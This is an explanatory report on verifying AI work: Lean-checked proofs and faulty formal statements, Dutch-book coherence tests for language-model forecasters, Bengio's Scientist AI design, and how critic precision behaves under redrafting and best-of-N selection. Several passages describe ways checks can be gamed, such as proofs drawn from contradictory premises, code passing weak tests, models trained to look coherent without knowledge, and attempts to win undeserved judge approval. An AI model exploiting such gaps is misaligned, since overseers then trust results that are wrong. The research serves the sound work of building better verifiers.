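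The project described in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) wrote that statement well before anyone had a proof, so nobody could have adjusted it to suit one.

Other checks guarded against altered definitions and added axioms. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, confirmed that 8,322 Mathlib files matched the official copies byte for byte. Without this check, someone could have kept the familiar statement but changed a definition it depends on. A Lean file can also declare new axioms, and a proof that assumes its own conclusion as an axiom will compile. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, found that the main theorems depended only on Lean's three standard axioms, and explained why the formal statements mean what they should.

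The kernel itself can have bugs. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) mentions that Lean has had one that affected its soundness, the guarantee that it never accepts a false proof. The communities therefore used several checkers, two of which have formal proofs of their own soundness that assume only that set theory is sound.

### When the formal statement is wrong

In October 2026, OpenAI released a large collection of AI-written mathematics papers, and 290 of the theorems came with Lean code. According to Xena, the code for around 38 of them didn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only a corollary from the paper, so the code doesn't confirm the conjecture. OpenAI had never said that the code covered the main results, but a reader who saw that a paper came with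 Lean code could easily have assumed it did.

*Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) looks for faulty statements in five collections of Lean problems that researchers use to test AI provers. The paper's programs searched 13 versions of the collections, containing about 10,000 problems, and produced 4,833 warnings. For 398 of these warnings, the programs proved that something was wrong, for instance by finding a counterexample. Many problems appear in several versions and a warning may be a false alarm, so the totals aren't error rates. Of the 398 proven faults, 208 are in one collection, ProverBench, apparently because it declared many of its statements as axioms.

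Many of the warnings concern arithmetic. Lean's natural numbers have no negatives, so 2 − 3 equals 0, and division by zero also gives 0. Translating "(a − b) + b = a" with natural numbers therefore produces a false statement, since (2 − 3) + 3 equals 3, not 2. Other translations omit part of the problem. One problem asked for a proof of an inequality and for the cases where the two sides are equal, but the formal version included only the inequality.

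A contradiction in the premises is worse, because anything follows from it. An earlier version of one problem described a smallest period in a way that no number could satisfy. A prover could derive the conclusion from that impossible premise without doing any of the intended mathematics. The kernel would be right to accept the proof, because it checks only whether the conclusion follows from the premises, not whether the premises can all be true.

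Such faults can make a prover look better or worse than it is. Ammanamanchi and colleagues gave 20 statements with proven faults to two provers from 2025, and neither proved any. After corrections, DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B proved three and Kimina-Prover-8B proved two. But when the researchers tested provers on a collection in which people had strengthened statements that were too weak, the scores fell.

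Language models can help find mistranslations, but they raise many false alarms. On 92 problems with known labels, GPT-5.2, which OpenAI has since replaced, found 91% of the errors, but only 24% of its objections were right, so a person still had to review them. Fully automatic systems also make mistakes. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, reports a precision of 84.5% for a system that translates answers into formal statements and then tries to prove them, so about one in six accepted answers was wrong. If the proof checker worked properly, mistranslation is the most likely cause of those errors.

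Trying to prove a statement is a good way to discover that it is wrong. Aristotle, an AI prover built by Harmonic, found a trivial proof for the formal version of a problem posed by Paul Erdős, and only then did anyone notice that this version was weaker than what Erdős had meant. *Vero* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that build formally verified software, uses this effect by letting an agent submit a proof that the specification is faulty instead of solving the task. The agent can show that the official solution breaks the specification, that no program could satisfy a requirement, or that requirements that can each be met alone cannot all be met together. *Vero* includes this option because such errors can survive both compilation and human review.

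### Premises from the model under test

A checker can be sound and still test the wrong thing if it gets its instructions from the model it is supposed to check. Yin (2026), in *Grading the Graders*, calls this trust recursion. Yin built a system in which a language model split a mathematics problem into parts and solved them, a computer algebra program checked the results, and the model combined them into an answer. The checker gave the right verdict in all 42 of its own test cases. Yet over three runs the full system solved 16, 15 and 13 of 20 problems, while the model alone solved all 20 each time.

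Yin traced the checking failures to mistakes the model made before or after the check. Sometimes the model posed the wrong subproblem, and the program checked an answer to that. The model could also state the wrong condition for the program to test. Sometimes it changed a result while combining the parts, after the check was over. The comparison left the checker no room to improve the results, because the model alone already got every problem right. Harder problems might have shown some benefit, but the comparison does show that adding a reliable checker can make a system worse.

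In one failure, the system proposed a condition that was correct but incomplete. The problem asked which values of a make the maximum of a function such as |x − a| + 1 equal to 3 on the interval from 0 to 2. For this function, both a = 0 and a = 2 work, with the maximum at x = 2 and x = 0 respectively. The system proposed only a = 2, and the program substituted that value, found that it worked, and approved the answer. Checking only the proposed value could not reveal the missing one. Yin's remedy is to have the program solve the equation itself and compare the full set of solutions with the proposed one. This catches the omission if the model has given the program the right equation.

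An argument can be incomplete even when every step has a valid formal proof. Yin gives the example of Safe, which uses Lean to check each step of a model's reasoning. Lean's kernel checks the proofs, but a language model writes the statements to be proved and may leave out a case.

One way to limit this is to tie each premise to a source outside the model. Handschuh, Wiegand and Raichle (2026), in *Hybrid AI Patterns*, describe current versions of Nye and colleagues' design under the name "Model Proposes, Rules Dispose". The rules can accept a proposal, refuse it with a reason or narrow it. When a model extracts a fact from a contract, such as the customer's name, it must also supply a quotation. A program then checks that the quotation appears word for word in the contract and that the name appears in the quotation. The rules also keep "unknown" separate from "false", so a fact the model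 failed to extract isn't automatically treated as false. Handschuh and colleagues add that a model alone did at least as well as the combined system in some of their measurements.

The quotation test catches a model that invents a clause, but not one that quotes a genuine clause and misses the amendment two pages later.

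## Checking a draft for probabilistic consistency

A single forecast is hard to prove wrong, because a 70% chance of rain may have been reasonable even if the day stays dry. But if the forecaster also gives a 40% chance of no rain, as in the earlier example of incoherence, the two probabilities add up to 110%, so we know at least one of them is wrong before we see the weather.

A forecaster that bets at inconsistent probabilities can be made to lose money whatever happens. Suppose it gives rain a 70% chance and no rain a 40% chance, and will buy or sell tickets at those probabilities, where each ticket pays $1 if its event happens. Someone sells the forecaster a rain ticket for 70 cents and a no-rain ticket for 40 cents. The seller collects $1.10 and pays out $1 on exactly one of the tickets, making 10 cents whether or not it rains. A set of bets that wins against a forecaster in every possible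 outcome is called a Dutch book.

Andrews (2026), in *Revealed Rationality*, proposes testing language models with Bruno de Finetti's 1937 theorem. Under this theorem, a forecaster's stated probabilities for any finite collection of events are coherent exactly when no Dutch book, a set of bets that guarantees the forecaster a loss, exists against them.

One direction is easy to see. If the probabilities fit some distribution, every bet at those prices makes zero profit on average under that distribution. A profit that averages zero can't be positive in every outcome, so there is no Dutch book.

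Conversely, if a forecast is incoherent, some set of bets against it wins in every outcome. Each possible outcome can be written as a list with a one for every event that happens and a zero for every event that doesn't. The coherent forecasts are the weighted averages of these lists, and they form a shape with flat sides. An incoherent forecast lies outside this shape, so a flat surface can separate the two. The direction perpendicular to that surface, pointing towards the shape, gives the stakes for the bets.

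This second direction makes the test complete. If the best bettor can't guarantee a profit, no other test of the same probabilities can show that they are incoherent. The test doesn't need an answer key, because it uses only the stated probabilities and the logical relations between the events.

### Incoherence as guaranteed profit

Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, measure incoherence by the largest profit that a bettor can guarantee per unit staked:

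profit = max over *b* of ( min over *j* of Σᵢ *b*ᵢ(*M*ᵢⱼ − *p*ᵢ) ), with Σᵢ |*b*ᵢ| ≤ 1

Here *p*ᵢ is the model's probability for event *i*, and *b*ᵢ is the stake on that event, which is negative for a bet against it. *M*ᵢⱼ is 1 if event *i* happens in outcome *j* and 0 if it doesn't. The sum is the bettor's profit in outcome *j*. The minimum is the profit in the bettor's worst outcome, and the maximum is the highest worst-case profit that any allowed set of stakes can achieve. Without the limit on total stakes, a bettor with a Dutch book could increase the guaranteed profit indefinitely by making larger bets. This is a linear program, a standard type of problem that computers solve quickly when the list of outcomes is short.

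In one unusually incoherent set of answers, a model estimated probabilities for a stock's return on the next day, measured in standard deviations. It gave a probability of 0.4000 that the return would fall between −1 and 0, and 0.3833 that it would fall between 0 and 1. The two events exclude each other, so the probability of a return between −1 and 1 should have been their sum, 0.7833, but the model gave 0.8167.

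The bettor buys a third of a ticket on each of the two narrow ranges and sells a third of a ticket on the wide one. The purchases cost 0.7833/3, or 0.26110, and the sale brings in 0.8167/3, or 0.27223. The bettor keeps the difference of 0.01113 wherever the return lands. If it lands in either narrow range, the third of a unit collected on that ticket covers the third owed on the wide one, and if it lands anywhere else, no ticket pays.

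The profit also measures how far the three numbers are from being coherent. The smallest adjustment that would make them coherent is to raise the first two by 0.01113 each and lower the third by the same amount. The right probabilities must be coherent, so at least one of the model's numbers is off by at least 0.011. A profit of zero sets neither a minimum nor a maximum on the error.

### How incoherent the models were

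Andrews and Sarkar tested 15 models on 100 stock-days, two stocks on each of 50 trading dates between August and December 2025. In the basic version, the model saw the stock's previous 60 daily returns but not its name. The next day's return could fall into any one of four ranges, which combine into 14 events that are neither impossible nor certain. The model gave a probability for each event in a separate session, so it couldn't see its other answers. Users' questions often reach a model the same way, one at a time and from different people.

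The average profit ranged from 0.002067 for GPT-OSS-120B, a downloadable OpenAI model from August 2025, to 0.1994 for Mistral Small 3.2, nearly 100 times as much. The 15 models also included Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which newer versions have since replaced. Even GPT-OSS-120B allowed a profit of at least 0.01 on 6 of the 100 stock-days. The models reported four decimal places, so rounding could account for at most 0.00005.

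The models differed much less in accuracy. Andrews and Sarkar measured it with the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't). Lower scores are better, and the models' scores ranged only from 0.1966 to 0.2157, probably because next-day stock returns are very hard to predict.

The two rankings still agreed closely (rank correlation 0.91, where 1 means an identical order), so more coherent models tended to be more accurate. Several of the models may have been trained on data from the test period. This could in principle have produced some of the correlation, because a model that had memorized every outcome would be both perfectly accurate and perfectly coherent. However, Brier scores near 0.2 suggest that the models hadn't memorized much.

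Andrews and Sarkar tested the effect of adding a note from the person requesting the forecast to GPT-OSS-120B's prompt. Most of the seven notes made the answers less coherent, and the worst increased incoherence about tenfold. The two most harmful were a gut feeling that the probability was around 70%, from someone who admitted knowing little about forecasting, and a remark that the person felt optimistic. Even mentioning a phone battery at 70% or a morning coffee had a measurable effect. An optimistic investor could conceivably know something about the stock, but that would justify shifting all the probabilities together, not making them conflict.

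Relevant information could also increase incoherence. It rose when the prompt named the company, and rose further when the prompt added a news headline. It also rose when the prompt told the model to count past returns in each range and then apply its judgement, but fell when the prompt supplied those counts.

Asking about all 14 events in one prompt reduced incoherence the most, almost to the level of rounding error. Averaging five answers helped only a little, because 95% of the answers were the same every time. So the model could produce consistent probabilities when given all the questions together, but it didn't work out the related events when given only one.

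If the proposer lists all its probabilities in one reply, it can adjust them until they add up, and a consistency check will find little even if the forecast is poor. Asking for the probabilities in separate sessions is more likely to reveal a conflict, but it takes more computation, and the critic has to know which events to ask about.

The number of possible outcomes also makes checking difficult. Thirty unrelated yes-or-no events have more than a billion combinations, and Dragonevskiy (2026) notes in *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* that checking full coherence is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every large case. Practical critics therefore check small groups of events, but they can miss conflicts this way. For example, if a draft gives three candidates for one office a 40% chance each, any two of these probabilities are compatible, but all three add up to 120%.

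### Checking one rule at a time

Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, had already tested models against individual rules to find mistakes in systems that may know more than the people checking them. They showed, for example, that Leela Chess Zero, a chess program far stronger than any human, sometimes estimated very different winning chances for a position after it was rotated or reflected in a way that made no difference to the game, so at least one of the two estimates had to be wrong.

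Fluri and colleagues also asked GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4, both now old models, to forecast events and their opposites. The two probabilities should add up to 100%, but the total was off by more than 20 percentage points in 52.6% of cases for GPT-3.5-turbo and 10.9% for GPT-4. GPT-4 was only a little better than GPT-3.5-turbo at following Bayes' rule, which connects the probability of A given B with that of B given A. In a follow-up experiment, they told GPT-4 to write out the opposite question and answer both together. Large negation errors fell to 2.9%, but large disagreements between paraphrases of the same question rose from 12.5% to 17.3%, and consistency with Bayes' rule didn't improve.

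*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024, presented at ICLR 2025) extended this work to ten checks. It measures a violation by the profit a trader could make from it in a prediction market whose prices respond to trades. By this measure, errors near 0 or 1 are more serious. For example, if a model gives an event and its opposite probabilities of 0.5 and 0.6, the total is off from 1 by 0.1, and the same is true of 0.89 and 0.01. But the violation is about 0.010 for the first pair and 0.057 for the second.

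The table lists six of the checks, each with the correlation between violation size and Brier score across the forecasters tested. A positive correlation means that less consistent forecasters also tended to be less accurate.

| Check | What must hold | Correlation, prediction-market questions | Correlation, questions from news articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | P(A) + P(not A) = 1 | 0.60 | −0.36 |
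| Paraphrase | Two wordings of a question get the same probability | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| Consequence | If A implies B, P(A) is no higher than P(B) | 0.51 | 0.21 |
| Conjunction | P(A and B) is no higher than P(A) or P(B), and no lower than P(A) + P(B) − 1 | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| Conditional probability | P(A) × P(B given A) = P(A and B) | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Expected evidence | P(A) = P(A given B) × P(B) + P(A given not B) × P(not B) | 0.20 | −0.11 |

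The conditional check was the best guide to accuracy on the market questions and one of the best on the news questions. One reason may be that a forecaster who answers 50% to everything fails this check, because 0.5 × 0.5 is 0.25, not 0.5, but passes the other five in the table. The negation check is the easiest to understand and automate, but it was a poor guide to accuracy on the news questions.

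The correlations come from a small number of forecasters built on eight models from 2024, and Paleka and colleagues left out any forecaster that did worse than answering 50% every time. They also point out that better models tend to be both more consistent and more accurate, so consistency may not be what makes a forecast good. OpenAI's o1-mini, a reasoning model from 2024, was also inconsistent, failing the negation check on more than half of the question pairs. A pair counted as a failure if the violation was at least as bad as giving a question and its negation probabilities of 0.5 and 0.6.

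### Why repairing the numbers didn't help

If inconsistent forecasters are less accurate, making their forecasts consistent might seem likely to improve them. Paleka and colleagues built ArbitrageForecaster to try this. Given a question, it works as follows:

1. It writes a related question, such as the opposite of the original.
2. It asks the underlying model, GPT-4o-mini, for a probability for each.
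3. It calculates the consistent probabilities with which a trader would make the largest guaranteed profit against the model's answers.
4. It returns the adjusted probability for the original question.

The repaired forecasts were more consistent on the checks that ArbitrageForecaster used, and repeating the process made them more consistent still. But they weren't reliably more consistent on other checks, or reliably more accurate.

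This is surprising at first, because a mathematical guarantee seems to imply the opposite. Dragonevskiy, extending an earlier result, proves that moving a set of probabilities to the nearest coherent set lowers its total squared error whatever the outcome. In the stock example above, changing each of the three numbers by 0.01113 reduces their total squared error by about 0.00037, whatever the return turns out to be. That gain is tiny compared with an average Brier score of around 0.2.

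The guarantee also covers only the total error, whereas ArbitrageForecaster returns one answer. Suppose a model gives an event a 90% chance and its opposite 30%. The nearest coherent pair is 80% and 20%. If the event happens, the total squared error falls from 0.10 to 0.08, as guaranteed. But the error on the original question rises from 0.01 to 0.04, because the repair adjusted an accurate answer to fit an inaccurate one. Dragonevskiy found a similarly mixed result when repairing a small model's answers without retraining it. Accuracy rose by 8.5 percentage points on pairs of opposite questions but fell by about 3 points on pairs of paraphrases.

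Training a model on real outcomes targets accuracy directly, and may also improve consistency. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-8B, a small downloadable model, on about 52,000 questions drawn from news articles. They rewarded correct answers and well-judged confidence, but not consistency. The model's violations on the ten checks from Paleka and colleagues fell by 15% overall and by 75% on conjunction, but rose by 46% on negation. A developer who ran only the negation check would have concluded that the training had made the forecaster worse.

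### Coherent and wrong

Andrews and Sarkar separate coherence from accuracy with the example of a forecaster who is certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150%. The forecaster is coherent because giving a probability of 1 to every event that includes this outcome, and 0 to every event that excludes it, is a valid probability distribution. Anyone who bet against the forecaster would almost certainly win, but would not have a Dutch book, because the bets would lose if every stock did rise by 150%.

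Dragonevskiy's experiments show that a real model can end up in a similar state. In the first experiment to involve training, Dragonevskiy took a model with 1.5 billion parameters, very small by current standards, and penalised it by the profit that a bettor could make against it. Incoherence on pairs of opposite statements fell from 0.237 to 0.003, but in two of the four runs the model became no better than chance at simple chains of reasoning. Dragonevskiy found two kinds of collapse. The model either gave everything a probability of 50% or gave extreme probabilities that agreed with one another but no longer had much to do with the truth. When a follow-up experiment added a penalty for errors on statements whose truth was known, eight of ten runs stayed stable.

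Low incoherence can also hide overconfidence in a model that nobody has trained to be coherent. Dragonevskiy measured almost no incoherence within a single question format in a 7-billion-parameter model, but the model was close to certain about most of its answers. Asked the same questions in a different format, the model was often just as certain of different answers, especially about the heights of mountains and the lengths of rivers.

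So passing a coherence check is a poor reason to accept a forecast, but a large violation proves an error if two conditions hold. First, the events must have the logical relation that the check assumes. Two questions that look like opposites may have different deadlines, for example, and then their probabilities needn't add up to 100%. Second, the model must have had the same information each time, since a forecast may reasonably change after a news report.

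Very small inconsistencies deserve less attention. A model that gives a candidate a 48% chance on one run and 50% on the next is incoherent, but its forecast may still be useful, and a critic that required perfect agreement would reject almost everything. A large inconsistency is worth rechecking, but the critic can't determine which number should change, so it can only send the whole group of questions back to the proposer.

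The check is most valuable when the answer won't be known for years. Paleka and colleagues published 3,000 checks on questions that resolve by 2028, and Andrews and Sarkar ran theirs on stock returns up to ten years ahead. No Brier score can be computed until the outcomes are known, so a contradiction may be the only available evidence of error. That evidence loses value once developers train a model to pass the check, because the model can learn to give consistent answers without learning anything about the world, as happened in the collapsed runs.

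### Scientist AI

In most proposer and critic systems, a probability is at most a label on an answer. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who founded the nonprofit LawZero to pursue the idea, has proposed a system whose main output is the probabilities of claims. His *Towards a Cautious Scientist AI with Convergent Safety Bounds* describes an early version, which would keep track of every plausible explanation of the data and reject an action if any of them predicted serious harm.

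*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes the current design. Its central part, the Predictor, estimates the probability that a statement is true given some context. This estimate is meant to approximate the Bayesian posterior, the probability that follows from combining a broad set of starting assumptions with all the training data. Training never rewards the Predictor for the effects of its answers on the world, because Bengio and colleagues want it to have no stake in what happens.

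The training data keeps facts separate from claims. A measurement, a proved theorem or the output of a program goes in as a fact. Nearly everything else goes in as a record that someone said it. A claim on a Flat Earth website, for instance, becomes the true statement that the website made the claim. A user can then ask for the probability that the claim itself is true, rather than what a person would probably write about it.

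A second component, the Explainer, proposes intermediate statements that might help settle a question, such as the steps of a proof sketch for a mathematical conjecture. The Predictor estimates the probability of each statement and of the conclusion given those statements, and the system averages over several such explanations. The Explainer acts as the proposer and the Predictor as the critic. Bengio and colleagues compare the Predictor's direct answers to Kahneman's fast System 1 and the Explainer's arguments to the slower System 2.

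In this design, requiring coherent probabilities should expose explanations that merely sound good. Suppose the Predictor gives a proof sketch a 95% chance of being right, and the conjecture a 90% chance of being true if the sketch is right. The conjecture must then have a probability of at least 0.95 × 0.90, or about 86%. If the Predictor's direct estimate for the conjecture is 20%, training would penalise the inconsistency. Before releasing any answer, the system also estimates how much doing so would raise the chance of specified harms, and withholds the answer if the increase is too large.

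A serious objection is that most of the training data consists of claims, not established facts. Outside mathematics and science, the data might rarely mark a statement as true, so the Predictor could learn to take "X is true" to mean roughly "people who write about X tend to believe it". Its probabilities could be coherent under that reading, in which case no Dutch book would reveal the mistake.

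Bengio and colleagues reply that the design forces the Predictor to consider separately whether a claim is true. Whenever the data records that someone asserted X, the Explainer must include "X is true" among the possible explanations, along with others such as the speaker's motives. A real fact can explain many independent reports as well as any direct measurements, so they expect training to favour that explanation over a separate story for each speaker. They describe this as an assumption that needs testing. They also specify what the labelling of facts and claims must achieve, but give no algorithm for it.

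In *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, a talk on the project, Bengio (2025) defended a more limited guarantee. (ELK, or eliciting latent knowledge, is the problem of getting a model to report what it knows.) With enough data and computing power, the system's confident answers would be reliable, though it might still answer "unknown" when it could have worked out the truth. When an audience member asked which part might be hardest, Bengio said that the statements inside the system could drift away from their ordinary meaning, and suggested tests that compare the system's usage with that of a normal language model.

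## What a critic's approval is worth

The probability that an approved answer is correct depends on the critic's two error rates and on the share of drafts that were correct before the critic saw them. The error rates alone aren't enough, because they describe what the critic does with drafts already known to be correct or wrong. The share of correct drafts depends on the proposer and on how hard the problems are.

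Call that share π. Let *a* be the share of correct drafts that the critic accepts (one minus the false rejection rate) and *f* the share of wrong drafts that it accepts (the false acceptance rate). Of all drafts, π*a* are correct and accepted, and (1 − π)*f* are wrong and accepted. Precision, the share of accepted answers that are correct, follows from Bayes' rule:

precision = π*a* / (π*a* + (1 − π)*f*)

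Suppose a critic accepts 90% of correct drafts and 30% of wrong ones. If half of 1,000 drafts are correct, it accepts 450 correct drafts and 150 wrong ones, so 75% of the accepted answers are correct. If only a tenth are correct, the same critic accepts 90 correct drafts and 270 wrong ones, so only 25% of the accepted answers are correct.

Equivalently, approval multiplies the odds that a draft is correct by *a*/*f*, which is 3 for this critic. Even odds become 3 to 1, and odds of 1 to 9 become 1 to 3. Because the odds after approval depend on the odds before it, precision measured on one set of problems doesn't carry over to a harder set. For example, QED's 17 correct approvals out of 17 are little evidence of how reliable its approvals would be on problems its proposer usually gets wrong.

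Lowering a critic's false acceptance rate raises its precision much more than lowering its false rejection rate. On the problems where a tenth of drafts are correct, a critic that accepted every correct draft and 30% of the wrong ones would have a precision of 27%. A critic that accepted only half the correct drafts but just 1% of the wrong ones would have a precision of 85%.

A critic checking proofs of famous open problems needs a very low *f*, the share of wrong proofs it accepts, because correct drafts are so rare. Suppose one draft proof in 10,000 is correct. A critic that accepts 90% of correct proofs and 1% of wrong ones would be wrong in more than 99% of its approvals. If *f* is zero, every approved proof is correct, however rare correct drafts are. A Lean proof can therefore settle such a problem, provided the formal statement expresses the problem correctly.

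Repeated checks can also help. Huang and Yang's rule requires five approvals. Under that rule, the critic in the example would multiply the odds by 3⁵, or 243, raising them from 1:9 to 27:1, but only if its five verdicts were independent.

### What redrafting does to precision

Most loops write a new draft when the critic rejects one. Suppose a system faces 1,000 easy problems, on which 90% of drafts are correct, and 1,000 hard ones, on which 10% are. It uses the same critic (90% and 30%), and after each pass it writes new drafts for the problems that still have no accepted answer. The table gives the expected results.

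| Pass | Problems tried | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Precision in this pass | Precision so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,000 | 900 | 300 | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 800 | 187 | 178 | 51% | 69% |
| 3 | 435 | 58 | 111 | 34% | 66% |
| 4 | 266 | 27 | 71 | 28% | 64% |
| All passes, until every problem has an accepted answer | | 1,214 | 786 | | 61% |

In the first pass, the critic accepts 1,200 answers. Of these, 840 are to easy problems, with 96% correct, and 360 are to hard problems, with 25% correct. Most of the answers the critic rejects are to hard problems, so hard problems make up 80% of the second pass and 94% of the third. By the end, the critic has accepted 1,000 answers from each group, so overall precision is the average of 96% and 25%, or about 61%.

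The number of drafts it took to get an approval is also evidence of whether the answer is correct. Here, an answer approved on the first try has a 75% chance of being correct, compared with 28% for one approved on the fourth. A system that reports only "approved" leaves out the number of drafts.

The example assumes that each new draft is a fresh attempt, as likely to be correct as the last. A loop that revises a draft in response to useful criticism may do better, since the share of correct drafts could rise with each round. The loop will do worse if the revisions only make a wrong draft more convincing.

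### The ceiling on weaker models

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan gave the first full statement of this limit in *Inference Scaling fLaws* (2024). They presented a revised version, *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026. At the time of the first version, many researchers hoped that a cheap, weak model could match an expensive one by trying again until its answer passed a check. That hope was reasonable for checks that never accept a wrong answer, but Stroebl and colleagues studied ordinary checks, which sometimes do.

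The researchers used two collections of short Python problems, HumanEval and MBPP. Each problem comes with a few unit tests, which run the code on sample inputs and check the results against the correct ones. These tests served as the verifier. A program counted as correct only if it also passed the many additional tests in the extended versions of the collections, HumanEval+ and MBPP+. The researchers collected at least 200 programs per problem from each model on HumanEval+ and 50 on MBPP+.

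One HumanEval problem is to write a function that returns only the positive numbers in a list. CodeGen-6B, an early code model, wrote a function that also rounded every number down to an integer. The original tests contained only integers, so the function passed. An extended test with 2.5 in the list exposed the mistake.

Programs that passed the original tests were more likely to fail the extended ones if a weaker model wrote them. Across several model families, this false-pass rate rose almost linearly as the model's single-attempt accuracy fell. Most of the effect came from programming problems with poor tests.

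This limits the accuracy a weak model can reach. Sampling more programs for a problem makes it more likely that one will pass, but doesn't change the chance that a passing program is correct. With unlimited attempts, the model's accuracy therefore approaches its average precision across the problems. If a stronger model's accuracy on a single attempt is higher than that, the weaker model can't catch up, however many attempts it makes. Several of the models couldn't catch up with GPT-4o, OpenAI's main model in 2024, for this reason.

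A developer who uses the same tests to select programs and to score the system could easily miss the ceiling, because every selected program would count as correct. The same mistakes can also enter training data, since developers often train models on answers that have passed a verifier.

The models are old, and the experiments cover only short programs with tests written by people. Stroebl and colleagues left open what happens when a language model writes the tests, as it often would in practice. They also assumed that the extended tests catch every mistake, but any they missed would lower the true ceiling further. Regardless of these limitations, the general argument applies whenever a system samples repeatedly from the same proposer and the verifier accepts some wrong answers.

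### When wrong answers are costly

If a wrong answer does no more harm than no answer, redrafting is always worth trying, because each pass in the table adds some correct answers. But a wrong answer is often worse than none, such as when it adds a security hole to working software. First Proof's negative marks also made a wrong answer worse than none for its contestants.

Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 1 point, and no answer scores zero. In the table, the first pass then gains 600 points and the second about 10, but the third loses 54, so the system should stop after two passes. If a wrong answer loses 2 points, the system should stop after one pass. If a wrong answer loses more than 3 points, the system shouldn't answer at all, because even the first pass lowers the score. These figures don't account for the computation used.

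Stroebl and colleagues ran this calculation on their HumanEval programs, allowing up to 200 attempts per problem and setting the penalty for a wrong program at 0 to 8 times the benefit of a correct one. At a penalty of 4, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four Llama 3.1 and Code Llama models they plotted. At lower penalties, the best limit varied a good deal. False passes rose steeply with more attempts for Llama 3.1 70B but only gradually for the Code Llama models, and the researchers found no obvious reason for the difference.

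They also built a simple model with easy and hard problems, much like the example above, and fitted it to the results of Llama 3.1 8B. In this model, 58% of the problems are easy, and 87% of programs for easy problems are correct, compared with 13% for hard ones. The tests accept every correct program and 25% of wrong ones. The best number of attempts is three if the penalty for a wrong program is 0.7 points, two if it is 1 and one if it is 2. With a penalty of 10, the best number was zero for almost all the models they fitted.

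In these figures, whether redrafting is an improvement depends on the alternative. A single program from the fitted model is correct 56% of the time, and a first program that passes the tests is correct 84% of the time. Redrafting until every program passes leaves 72% correct. That is better than using every first draft, but less reliable than using only the first drafts that pass and leaving the other problems unanswered.

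### Why small trials don't reveal the limit

Many critics give a score instead of the yes or no assumed so far, and the designer chooses the threshold for acceptance. A higher threshold rejects more wrong drafts but also more correct ones, so the system has to write more drafts before one passes. The average number is 1 / (π*a* + (1 − π)*f*). More computation therefore allows a stricter threshold.

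Dorner, Chen and colleagues (2025) proved in *ROC-n-reroll* that the proposer's accuracy and the critic's ROC curve completely determine the accuracy of redrafting on a single problem. The ROC curve plots the share of correct drafts the critic accepts against the share of wrong drafts it accepts, for every possible threshold.

What matters in the end is the corner of the curve where the critic accepts almost nothing. Let *r* be the value that *a*/*f* approaches as the threshold rises towards that corner. With unlimited drafts, accuracy approaches

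π*r* / (π*r* + 1 − π)

This is the precision formula again, with the ratio taken at the strictest thresholds. If a tenth of drafts are correct and *r* is 3, accuracy never gets past 25%. If *r* is 30, accuracy approaches 77%. If some threshold rejects every wrong draft but still accepts some correct ones, accuracy reaches 100%.

Two critics can perform equally well at a lenient threshold and very differently at a strict one. For example, both might accept 90% of correct drafts and 30% of wrong ones. If the designer raises each critic's threshold until it accepts only 30% of correct drafts, one might accept 10% of wrong drafts and the other only 1%. A trial with a few drafts per problem can use only lenient thresholds, so it would show the same accuracy for both.

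Dorner and colleagues proved that, whatever accuracy a system shows up to some number of drafts, some critics consistent with those results would eventually bring it to 0% as more drafts are added, and others would bring it to 100%. If higher critic scores are always more trustworthy, which is a reasonable assumption, accuracy can't decline, but it could still do anything from staying flat to reaching 100%.

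The same limit applies to best-of-N selection, in which the proposer writes N drafts and the system returns the one with the highest score. This method uses a predictable amount of computation and can write the drafts in parallel. But if a higher score always means a draft is more likely to be correct, redrafting until a draft passes a fixed threshold is at least as accurate for the same average number of drafts. The two methods approach the same accuracy as the number of drafts grows.

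The researchers tested the theory on school-level mathematics with small models from the Qwen3 and Llama families. On one problem, best-of-N selection with different critics gave almost the same accuracy for up to three drafts, but the results diverged with more. Across GSM8K, a collection of school word problems, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-32B were equally good critics when the system wrote few drafts, but Qwen3-32B was clearly better when it wrote more. A test with only a few drafts would therefore have given no reason to choose the larger critic.

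Measuring a low false acceptance rate directly takes many labelled mistakes. If a critic rejects all 100 wrong drafts in a test, its false acceptance rate could still plausibly be as high as 3%. Suppose one draft in 100 is correct and the critic accepts 90% of correct drafts. A false acceptance rate of 3% would then mean that 23% of accepted drafts are correct, while a rate of 0.1% would mean that 90% are, and the test can't distinguish between the two rates.

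A coarse scoring scale also limits how strict a threshold can be. If a critic scores drafts from 0 to 10 and gives many wrong ones a 10, no higher threshold can exclude them. Dorner and colleagues got a finer scale by averaging five scores for each draft. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026) reports that finer scores, repeated evaluation and separate criteria all improve best-of-N selection for AI agents on long tasks.

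Accuracy can fall as the number of candidates grows if the critic's highest scores are less trustworthy than those just below. Reddy and Karmakar (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Cognition*, showed this in a deliberately small experiment with programs of four instructions. One verifier ran each program, and the other was a simple statistical model that scored it from the instructions it contained. Programs selected by the first verifier from 2,048 candidates produced the right output on 83% of test inputs. The second verifier's selections were most accurate at around 512 candidates and had fallen to 10% by 2,048, although their scores kept rising. In a larger version of the experiment, the results levelled off instead of falling.

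They also tried language models as judges of ordinary Python programs. As the number of candidates grew, the weaker judge's choices fell further behind those made by running the tests, while a stronger judge did significantly better. Prompting another model to write programs that would win undeserved approval did not raise the judge's scores. Selection alone was enough to widen the gap, because the more honest attempts a system collects, the more likely it is that one contains a mistake the judge scores highly.

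### How much an imperfect critic can add

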